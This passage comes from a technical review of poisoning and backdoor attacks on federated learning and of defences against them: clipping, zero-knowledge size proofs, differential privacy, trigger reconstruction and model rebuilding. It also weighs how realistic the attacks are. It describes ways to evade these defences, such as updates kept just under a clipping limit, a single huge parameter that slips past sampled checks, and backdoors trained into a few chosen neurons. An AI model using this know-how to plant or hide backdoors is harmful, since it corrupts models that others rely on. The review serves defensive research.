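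Hu and colleagues ran all these tests themselves. They present FAROS as a defence against attackers who adapt, but the three attacks they tested are older ones that do not adapt to it. An attacker with several clients could have one of them send a very different update to increase the spread, which would lower the power and might hide the others. The paper gives no false-positive rate. Because the server keeps a fixed number of updates, it discards honest ones even in rounds without attackers, such as eight of 20 if it keeps 12.

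### Asking several clients to check the same update

Another way to reduce false positives is to have several clients inspect the same update, as CHORUS does. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to image classifiers, again in networks without a server. In its defence, ARGUS, each neighbour tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model it receives by searching for a small pattern that makes the model give most images the same label.

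Skewed data cause false alarms in this search. If most of a participant's images show birds, its training biases the model towards predicting "bird", and a neighbour may find a pattern that seems to trigger that label. Another neighbour with different data will usually find a different pattern, whereas both would find roughly the same one if the model had a real backdoor. Neighbours therefore compare the patterns they found and reject the model only if enough of them match.

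On three image datasets, ARGUS cut the attack success rate from over 70% to below 7%, and accuracy stayed within five points of an ideal defence given the attackers' identities. Neighbours that relied only on their own searches also stopped the backdoor, but they rejected so many honest models that accuracy fell sharply when data were skewed.

The comparison needs enough honest neighbours, because attackers can stay silent about an accomplice or falsely claim to have found the same trigger in an honest participant's model. The required number of matches must therefore exceed the number of attackers expected among the neighbours, but be low enough for the honest neighbours to reach. ARGUS also assumes that the trigger is a small patch in one part of the image, which does not hold for triggers such as the green cars in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack.

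## Defences that limit or repair the damage

Secure aggregation prevents a server from filtering updates, because it reveals only their total. If the first client in the earlier two-client example had contributed 1,000.4 instead of 0.4, the total would have been implausibly large, but the server could not have told which client was responsible. In a real system, the masks are spread evenly over the protocol's whole range of numbers, so a large masked contribution looks the same as a small one. *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that encryption makes even a simple check on an update's size difficult.

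An operator could run a filter inside a general-purpose cryptographic computation, but Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, consider this too resource-intensive to be practical. Checks need far fewer resources if clients split their updates between two or more servers that do not share what they receive, but people in the industry told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations had struggled to set this up, even when an outside non-profit ran one of the servers. Most of the defences in this section therefore need less information than a filter. They limit what any client can do, blur the result, or repair the model afterwards.

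### Norm clipping

In norm clipping, the server sets a maximum length $C$ and shrinks any longer update to that length:

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \Delta_i\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_i\rVert}\right)$$

Centred clipping with zero as the starting point and a maximum length of $C = 1$ scales an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, down to (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose the server averages 100 updates clipped to length 1, and five of them are malicious. Each can shift the average by at most 0.01, so together they can shift it by at most 0.05, however large they were before clipping. But this limit applies to each round separately, so if the same five clients push in the same direction for 100 rounds, they can shift the model by up to 5 if honest training doesn't undo any of the change.

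Early tests of clipping seemed to conflict. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* reported in 2019 that clipping and a little noise stopped its backdoors without hurting overall accuracy. A year later, edge-case backdoors succeeded despite both. Lycklama and colleagues found that whether clipping works depends on how common the attacker's target is. They tested common targets (ordinary sevens, green cars) and rare ones (sevens written in the European style, Southwest Airlines planes). One malicious client took part in every round, among 30 clients for the digits and 40 for the photographs.

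With a suitable clipping limit, the backdoor for common targets stayed below 10% success throughout training. The backdoor for rare targets reached 50% success after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on the photographs, because hardly any honest client had examples that would correct it. Adding a pixel pattern to the common targets made them behave like rare ones. Clipping does stop model replacement, since an attacker who took part in only one round failed with both kinds of target.

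The limit has to be close to the length of honest updates, because a looser one lets attackers scale up their updates and a tighter one slows training. Honest updates also shrink as the model converges, so a limit that suits the first round may be too loose later. Lycklama and colleagues instead had clients report the lengths of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. On the digits, this limit ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 during training. The median is hard to manipulate as long as most of the selected clients are honest, so the server does not need to verify the reported lengths. *SLVR* (2025) also uses a multiple of the median, but several parties calculate it together without seeing the individual lengths. They also check how each update affects accuracy on other clients' validation data.

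Clipping is less effective when the attacker controls more clients. On the digits, the backdoor for common targets almost never succeeded when up to 6.6% of the selected clients were malicious, but it succeeded more than 50% of the time when 26.7% were.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

Secure aggregation prevents the server from clipping individual updates, and malicious clients will not clip their own. Lycklama and colleagues' system, RoFL, therefore makes each client prove that its hidden update obeys the limit. The client first sends a commitment to every entry of the update, which the server cannot read and the client cannot later change. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof that the entries are within the limit, which reveals nothing else about them. The server can also combine the commitments into a commitment to the total.

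To limit the total length, the client also commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares add up to less than $C^2$. RoFL requires a separate proof that every entry is below $C$, because cryptographic arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, so a large entry can appear to have a small square. For example, if numbers wrap at 101, the square of 45 is 2,025, which leaves a remainder of 5, so an entry of 45 would pass a squared limit of 9.

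These proofs take a lot of computing time. The table shows the time per training round for an image classifier with 273,000 parameters and 48 clients. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the two times that exceed 2,000 seconds.

| What clients prove | Time per round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (secure aggregation only) | 21 s | 86% |
| Every entry is within the limit | 2,216 s | 85% |
| A random sample of entries is within the limit | 131 s | 85% |
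| The total length is within the limit | 2,250 s | 85% |
| The total length is within the limit, with compressed updates | 208 s | 82% |

For a model of about this size, each client also had to upload 51 MB to prove limits on the entries (48 times the size of the plain update) and 75 MB to prove a limit on the total length (72 times).

The server can save time by checking a random sample of entries, chosen after the client has committed to all of them. If 0.5% of the entries break the limit, a check of 3,700 entries has about a one in 100 million chance of missing every violation ($0.995^{3700} \approx 10^{-8}$). But an attacker who breaks the limit in only one of 262,000 entries will escape the same check almost 99% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack that changed so few parameters would have to be extremely sophisticated. That seems right for a backdoor, but an untargeted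 attacker might do serious damage by making a single parameter enormous.

### Other proof systems

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets the server check more than the size of an update. Each client splits its update, and a proof that it is valid, into shares and gives one to every other client. No small group of clients can reconstruct the update, but the clients can verify the proof together. An error-correcting code recovers the right answer even if some clients lie, as long as fewer than about a third are malicious. The server then leaves out the invalid updates and adds up the rest. In some other systems, the server can only detect a bad update and abandon the round, so one malicious client could stop training altogether.

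EIFFeL can run any check that can be written as a formula with public parameters and applied to one update at a time. For example, it could compare each update with a published reference direction, but this design does not cover Krum or FLAME, which compare clients with each other. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, a digit classifier reached the same accuracy as without poisoning, and each round took 2.4 seconds. Each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients, so with 1,000 clients, each would do about 100 times as much work per round.

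*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) needs only three message exchanges between the server and clients, compared with 9 to 13 for ACORN-robust, an earlier system with the same guarantee. Each client encrypts its update, proves that the update is within the limits, and shares the much smaller decryption key among a committee of a few hundred clients. The server removes clients with invalid proofs, and the committee helps it decrypt only the sum of the remaining updates.

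Using fewer exchanges saves a lot of time because phones drop out or answer late in each one. If a protocol can lose at most 10% of its clients overall, one with three exchanges can lose 3.3% in each, while one with ten can lose only 1% in each, so it has to wait longer for slow phones. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds to compute one sum, and ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341 seconds. Ma and colleagues estimated how much computation ACORN-robust needs because its designers had not implemented it.

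Armadillo is still practical only for small models. A client needs about 1.1 seconds of computing for an update with 1,000 entries and 15 seconds for one with 16,000. If the time kept growing in proportion to the update's size, the 1.7-million-parameter classifier from the first section would take each client about 26 minutes per round. Ma and colleagues say that large language models are out of scope. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) aims to reduce the computation by checking one masked response for the whole update instead of a separate range proof for each entry.

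*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* fixes the length of updates instead of only setting a maximum. Clients scale their updates to the same length and commit separately to the original length, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting a longer update. In the basic version, the server checks the scaled length itself, which assumes that the server is not colluding with a malicious client. An extension replaces this check with a proof that anyone can verify.

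A size proof guarantees no more than clipping does. LIE's small shifts and a gradual edge-case attack would both pass, because their updates are no larger than those from honest clients.

### Adding noise

The server can also add random noise to the sum, for which it does not need to see individual updates. The noise should drown out small malicious changes, and in the right amount it also provides differential privacy. This is a guarantee that one client's participation barely changes the probability of any outcome. If $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of clients that differ by one client, and $M$ is the training procedure, then for every set of possible models $O$,

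$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure.

The same inequality limits poisoning. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$, and a certain backdoor would appear by chance in 1% of training runs. One malicious client can raise this to at most about 2.7%, ignoring $\delta$. For $k$ malicious clients, the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With five, it is about 148, which puts the limit above 100% and makes it useless. Differential privacy for individual clients therefore protects against one or two attackers, but not a large group.

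The noise needed for this can overwhelm a model. If 100 clients send updates with a maximum length of 1, hiding one client requires noise in each parameter of roughly 0.01, the most that client can change the average. Across a million parameters, this noise has a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$, ten times the longest possible average update. With 10,000 clients per round, the length falls to 0.1. Much of the noise cancels out over many rounds, but differential privacy is clearly more practical with thousands of phones than with twenty hospitals. If each client adds enough noise to hide its own update from the server, the total is far larger, and Lycklama and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy impractical in many situations. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues add that non-IID data further weaken differential privacy as a defence.

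Researchers who use noise only against backdoors usually add too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Lian and colleagues combined clipping with noise that lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR10 by less than one percentage point. Against four attackers who used the full trigger, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 92% to 0.4% on images of digits, but only from 94% to 66% on images of clothing. The reduction on CIFAR10 was even smaller.

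### Certified robustness

CRFL (certifiably robust federated learning) gives a mathematical guarantee for individual predictions, whereas the tests above show only how a defence did against particular attacks. In every training round, the server clips the global model's parameters and adds noise to them. To classify an image after training, the server makes many noisy copies of the model and takes a vote of their predictions. If the winning class is far enough ahead, the vote is guaranteed to be the same as if the malicious clients had trained on clean data, though the winning class may still be wrong.

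The guarantee works because noise makes two similar models hard to tell apart. Suppose $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies that choose the winning class, $p_B$ is the share for the runner-up, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A standard result says that another model must give the same answer if its parameters are within a distance of

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

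where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. CRFL's own formula is more complicated because it has to work out how far poisoned data could have moved the model, and how much of the difference remains after further noisy rounds.

CRFL's certificate requires limits on the number of malicious clients, the share of their data that they poison, the size of the trigger and how much they scale up their updates. It also assumes that these clients attack in a single round and train honestly afterwards. The certificate needs a bound on how sharply the model's gradients change with the data. CRFL derives this bound for logistic regression, which has no hidden layers.

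A rough calculation suggests that such a certificate covers little. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and a vote of 95% to 5%, the safe distance is 0.016. In Lycklama and colleagues' digit test, clipping allowed updates with lengths of 0.24 to 0.86, so one malicious client out of 30 could move the model by 0.008 to 0.029 in a round. The certificate would cover about two rounds at the smaller movement and less than one at the larger. More noise would increase the safe distance, but only until the noisy copies stopped agreeing.

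### Removing a backdoor after training

An operator who suspects a backdoor can try to repair the finished model. The repair is compatible with secure aggregation if it uses only the global model and some clean data.

Neural Cleanse searches for the trigger. For each class, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign almost any image to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta,\; y\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

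Here $m$ is a mask that marks which pixels to replace, $\delta$ holds their new values, $y$ is the class under test, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. Suppose it takes about 100 pixels to make the model classify any image as a "car", "ship" or "dog", but only 14 to make it answer "bird". The model probably has a backdoor for "bird", and the 14 pixels approximate the trigger. The operator then adds this pattern to clean images and retrains the model to label them correctly.

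In Lian and colleagues' tests on split triggers, Neural Cleanse weakened the backdoors to varying degrees and lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Like ARGUS, it relies on the trigger being a small patch, so it may fail to detect natural triggers and patterns spread faintly over the whole image.

In fine-pruning, the operator runs clean images through the model, deletes the units that hardly respond, and retrains briefly on the same images. In the earlier example of a two-unit layer, this would delete the second unit, which the backdoor used and ordinary inputs did not activate. Fine-pruning fails if the attacker trains the backdoor into units that ordinary images also activate. As with FLTrust's root data, unrepresentative clean images can also do harm, because a unit that looks unused may be needed for rarer inputs. Clients can help by measuring which units respond to their own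 data, though malicious clients could give false reports. In Lian and colleagues' tests, which used 100 clean images, neither fine-pruning nor retraining alone removed the backdoors.

### Rebuilding the model

If the operator knows which clients were malicious, it could discard the model and train again without them. FedRecover makes this cheaper by reusing stored updates. During the original training, the server keeps every global model and every client's update. To rebuild the model, it starts again from the beginning and estimates what each remaining client would have sent:

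$$\hat\Delta_{i,t}=\Delta_{i,t}+B_t\,(\hat w_t-w_t)$$

This is much like FLDetector's prediction, except that the server adjusts the stored update $\Delta_{i,t}$ for the difference between the rebuilt model $\hat w_t$ and the original $w_t$, instead of for the change since the previous round. Errors in the estimates build up, so clients still have to compute real updates in some rounds, including the first and last few.

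FedRecover can deal with untargeted attacks as well as backdoors, because it rebuilds the whole model instead of looking for a trigger. But it depends on a separate method to identify the malicious clients, and any that this method misses will poison the new model too. It also needs a lot of storage. With 1.7 million parameters at four bytes each, one update takes 6.8 MB, so 100 clients per round for 2,000 rounds would fill about 1.4 terabytes. Because the server has to keep individual updates, FedRecover cannot work with ordinary secure aggregation, which is meant to prevent the server from collecting them.

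### Device attestation

If anyone can register a client, an attacker can easily create fake ones. RoFL and Armadillo assume that each participant has a registered cryptographic key, but a key does not prove that a real phone or user is behind it. With device attestation, a secure chip in the client's device signs a statement about the device and the software it is running. The server accepts only clients whose statement comes from a recognised manufacturer and lists the approved training program.

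The attacker then needs a real device for every client. To control 1% of ten million phones, the attacker would have to buy or compromise 100,000 of them, whereas without this requirement a program could simulate that many clients. If the chip also guarantees that the training program runs unaltered, the program can clip its own update, and the server no longer needs a computationally intensive proof of the update's size.

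Attestation does not show whether the training data are poisoned. A client can run the approved program on mislabelled images, and an attacker can use a genuine phone to photograph someone in trigger sunglasses. DPOT was designed for this situation. Once clipping is in place, forcing attackers to use data poisoning may not weaken a backdoor much. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests on common targets, data poisoning was at least 60% as successful as model poisoning under the same size limit. A server that relies on attestation also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and it excludes honest people whose devices run modified software or are too old to have such a chip.

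## How realistic the attacks are

Researchers have tested most poisoning attacks with far more malicious clients than a real attacker could probably control. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them at Google, conclude that poisoning threatens networks of phones much less than the literature suggests. They argue that phones are expensive to take over in large numbers, that the server selects only a few phones in each round, and that a defence that needs little computation can handle any malicious ones among them. Others add that malicious clients would struggle to coordinate. These arguments are strong for untargeted attacks on very large networks, but weaker for backdoors and small federations.

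### The cost of controlling clients

In experiments on untargeted attacks, the attacker often controls 20% of the clients. *XFED* points out that this would be 200,000 devices in a system with a million clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25. At that price, the 200,000 devices would cost $5 million and the 250 million phones more than $6 billion.

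The attacker would also have to break each phone's security, avoid malware scans and checks for tampered devices, and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone who managed all this could probably make more money from advertising fraud or stolen bank logins. An insider at the company that makes the app might control such a large share of the phones, but would probably control the server too.

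Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a malicious share of clients of up to 0.1% practical for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised devices. They also depend on the size of the network, because a given budget buys the same number of phones however many clients there are. An attacker with $25,000 could buy 1,000 phones, which is 0.0001% of a billion clients but 10% of 10,000. The limits therefore make more sense for a large app such as Gboard than for a small one.

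Fake clients are much cheaper than compromised real ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps fake clients out, and argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning. The advice is sensible, but their conclusion then depends on something like device attestation to exclude fake clients.

### Coordinating the clients

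Compromised phones are hard to coordinate. The network directing them may fail or be detected, and *XFED* points out that phones join and leave unpredictably. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add that a client that makes its update after seeing the honest ones has to wait for the slowest client, and may miss the server's deadline.

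*XFED*'s own attack avoids the problem because the malware on each phone acts alone. But the attacker still has to infect enough phones, perhaps through a malicious app or a compromised software update. *XFED*'s main tests assumed that 20% of the phones were infected.

A backdoor planted by one client also requires no coordination. Coordination matters more for attacks that keep adjusting their trigger, such as A3FL and IBA, because the malicious clients have to agree on the current version. Dao and colleagues note that IBA requires each client to train its trigger until it works well enough, which could take longer than a time-limited round allows.

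### How often the server selects an attacker

If a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious and the server selects $n$ clients at random from a large population, the probability that it selects at least one malicious client is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

If 1,000 of a million clients are malicious and the server selects 1,000 clients at random each round, the probability that a round includes at least one malicious client is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The table gives the probability for other cases.

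| Malicious share | 50 selected | 1,000 selected | 5,000 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% | 99% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues selected 25 or 50 clients per round in their simulations of phone networks, although they say that real systems may select up to 5,000. This choice strongly affects their most surprising claim, that even plain averaging is highly robust. Their model-poisoning attacker multiplies its update by a number such as $10^{20}$, so the model stops learning as soon as the server selects one malicious client. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, this happens after 200 rounds on average when the server selects 50 clients per round, but after two or three when it selects 5,000.

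Shejwalkar and colleagues also report the highest accuracy reached at any point in training. The good results for plain averaging may therefore largely reflect the model's accuracy before the attacker was first selected. An operator could restore that version after a collapse, but with 5,000 clients per round, the attacker would be selected so early that there would be little progress to recover. They also found that selecting more clients made this attack stronger.

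Some of their figures are also hard to interpret. For handwritten characters (FEMNIST), the paper's introduction gives an impact of 10 points for model poisoning and 2 for data poisoning, but its results section gives about 2 and 5. If the second pair is right, data poisoning did more harm on that dataset. The CIFAR10 simulation had 1,000 clients, so a 0.01% share would be a tenth of a client, and the researchers must have represented it in some other way.

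Random selection is a greater obstacle to attacks that need several malicious clients in the same round. If the server picks ten of 100 clients, an attacker who wants at least four of its own among them in 99% of rounds would have to control about 70 of the 100. An attacker with only ten of the 100 will have at least one client selected in 67% of rounds, and has a 13% chance of having at least one selected in every round of a given run of five. Chen and colleagues calculate that a five-round attack has only a one in 100,000 chance of happening when the server selects 10% of clients, but their figure is the chance that one particular client is selected five times in a row.

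### Are simple defences enough?

Shejwalkar and colleagues make a better case for servers that use a defence, which they test with a strong attack they designed. A malicious client trains its model to make more errors, then searches for the multiple of the resulting update that does the most damage under the server's rule. The attacker knows the rule and, for norm clipping, the maximum length.

Even so, with the shares of malicious clients they consider practical, the attacks they tested had an impact of no more than one point against norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. With 1% of clients malicious, the impact was still below one point in most settings. To see whether slow poisoning would work, they ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm clipping lost less than five points.

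Norm clipping also takes little computation. The amount grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of client updates. Without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR10 was 86.6% with clipping, the same as with plain averaging, but 46.9% with Krum.

An even simpler measure, limiting how many examples each client can use, worked well against data poisoning. The strongest data-poisoning attackers in these experiments trained on up to 50,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest CIFAR10 client had about 50. The client's software could enforce the limit, because a data-poisoning attacker doesn't modify that software.

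All these results concern untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, even though it has no effect as an untargeted attack. In Dao and colleagues' tests, clipping did little against some backdoors. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR10 near the end of the attack. The second is the number of rounds, out of about 300, for which the ASR stayed above 50% after the attackers left.

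| Attack | Plain averaging | Norm clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2%, 263 rounds | 48.9%, 127 rounds |
| Split pattern (DBA) | 37.8%, 0 rounds | 9.5%, 0 rounds |
| Edge-case | 46.6%, 0 rounds | 46.8%, 0 rounds |
| A3FL | 96.9%, 299 rounds | 90.0%, 299 rounds |
| IBA | 100%, 299 rounds | 100%, 299 rounds |

IBA's figures overstate the effect of poisoning, since its trigger already had an attack success rate of up to 60% before the malicious clients began to poison the model. The attackers also controlled 10% of the clients, at least a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. These tests therefore don't show whether an attacker who controls 0.01% of the clients could plant a lasting backdoor when the server clips updates.

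A defence also protects a system only if the operator uses it. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in real applications. Chen and colleagues later listed 14 software platforms for federated learning and found a defence against poisoning in only three (IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower). Protection may be somewhat more widely available than this suggests, since 12 of the 14 offer differential privacy, which normally includes clipping. However, the list doesn't show which of these platforms and features operators actually use.

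### Federations of a few organisations

Randomly selecting participants gives no protection when every organisation takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in this setting for other reasons. Contracts bind the organisations, professionals maintain their systems, and anyone who broke in would risk prosecution. An attacker would also have to stay in the system throughout training, whereas a typical data breach is brief and only involves stealing information. These are good reasons to expect fewer attacks, but they are not evidence that the model would survive one.

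They tested data poisoning by simulating 50 organisations that train on data from their customers, some of whom submit false data. The attack had no effect even under plain averaging, whether the dishonest customers all used one organisation or were spread among many, but it too was untargeted.

*Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) studied a backdoor planted by a single client. Like Neurotoxin, the attack uses parts of the network that training hardly changes. From these, the client picks the neurons that respond most usefully to its trigger and trains the backdoor into only those neurons. Using about 10% of the neurons, the attack had an ASR above 90% on tasks including eye disease detection and face recognition. In a test on loan records, it lowered ordinary accuracy by about 4.3%, compared with 21.3% for an earlier attack that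 scaled up the whole update.

Shi and colleagues also ran the attack on four existing platforms (TensorFlow Federated, PySyft, FATE and PaddleFL), and all four were vulnerable. These tests are more realistic than a simulation written for one paper, but the attack could still fail in a live service, where the operator might check the model or notice the loss of accuracy.

### Recurring faults in the experiments

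*Decoding FL Defenses* reviewed how 50 papers tested their defences. About 30% relied on MNIST, whose digits are so easy to classify that a model may withstand an attack even without a defence. About half gave clients similar data, which makes malicious updates easier to spot. Only 24% tested a network of many devices, where some defences, such as FLDetector and FedRecover, would not work because they rely on each client's past updates. Only 4% measured accuracy for individual clients.

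About 40% of the papers used only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels. An adaptive attack, which is designed to get past the defence being tested, is a stronger test. For example, a server that rejects any update longer than 1 will reject every malicious update of length 50. An adaptive attacker would submit updates of length 0.99, and only a test with such updates would show how much harm the rule allows.

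Other faults make attacks look stronger than they are. About 40% of the papers used an older training method in which clients take only one step per round, so training needs more rounds and the attacker gets more chances. Many attack papers also make the server select malicious clients on a schedule. Dao and colleagues found that DBA became stronger and lasted longer when its attackers all took part together. Lian and colleagues found that most studies of distributed backdoors report how many clients the attacker controls, but not how many of them the server selects.

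Some published results also depend on mistakes in the code. According to Dao and colleagues, most attacks add the trigger after the program has rescaled the image's pixel values, but a real attacker would have to add it before. Neurotoxin trained and tested its backdoor on the same data. The code for another attack, 3DFed, contained an error that weakened the defence the attack was meant to overcome.

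Chen and colleagues tried to correct several of these faults at once. They simulated random selection, slow devices and lost connections, used text and tables as well as images, and did not let attackers scale up their updates. Under these conditions, attacks were less stable and depended more on the dataset. Several that had seemed reliable either became much less effective or noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. Chen and colleagues recommend averaging the ASR over the last tenth of training, because if it swings between 10% and 90% from round to round, the same attack could look like a failure or a success depending on which round is last.

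Chen and colleagues call their setting practical, but it allows 1% to 10% of clients to be malicious, while Shejwalkar and colleagues allow at most 0.1%. In a network of a million phones, an attacker could control up to 100,000 phones in the first setting and up to 1,000 in the second.

### Evidence from real systems

The results above come from researchers' simulations and tests, not from attacks on services in use. *XFED* compares its hypothetical malware to Triada and Joker, which targeted phones, and Stuxnet, which targeted industrial equipment. These cases show that malicious software can spread widely or stay hidden, but none of them involved poisoning federated learning.

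A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that no one has poisoned a deployed model. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that could have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% because of an attack. The operator has no unpoisoned copy for comparison and may assume that 82% is the best the model can do. A backdoor is even harder to notice. If the server uses secure aggregation, it also has no individual updates to examine afterwards. A company that did find a poisoned model might prefer to repair it quietly.
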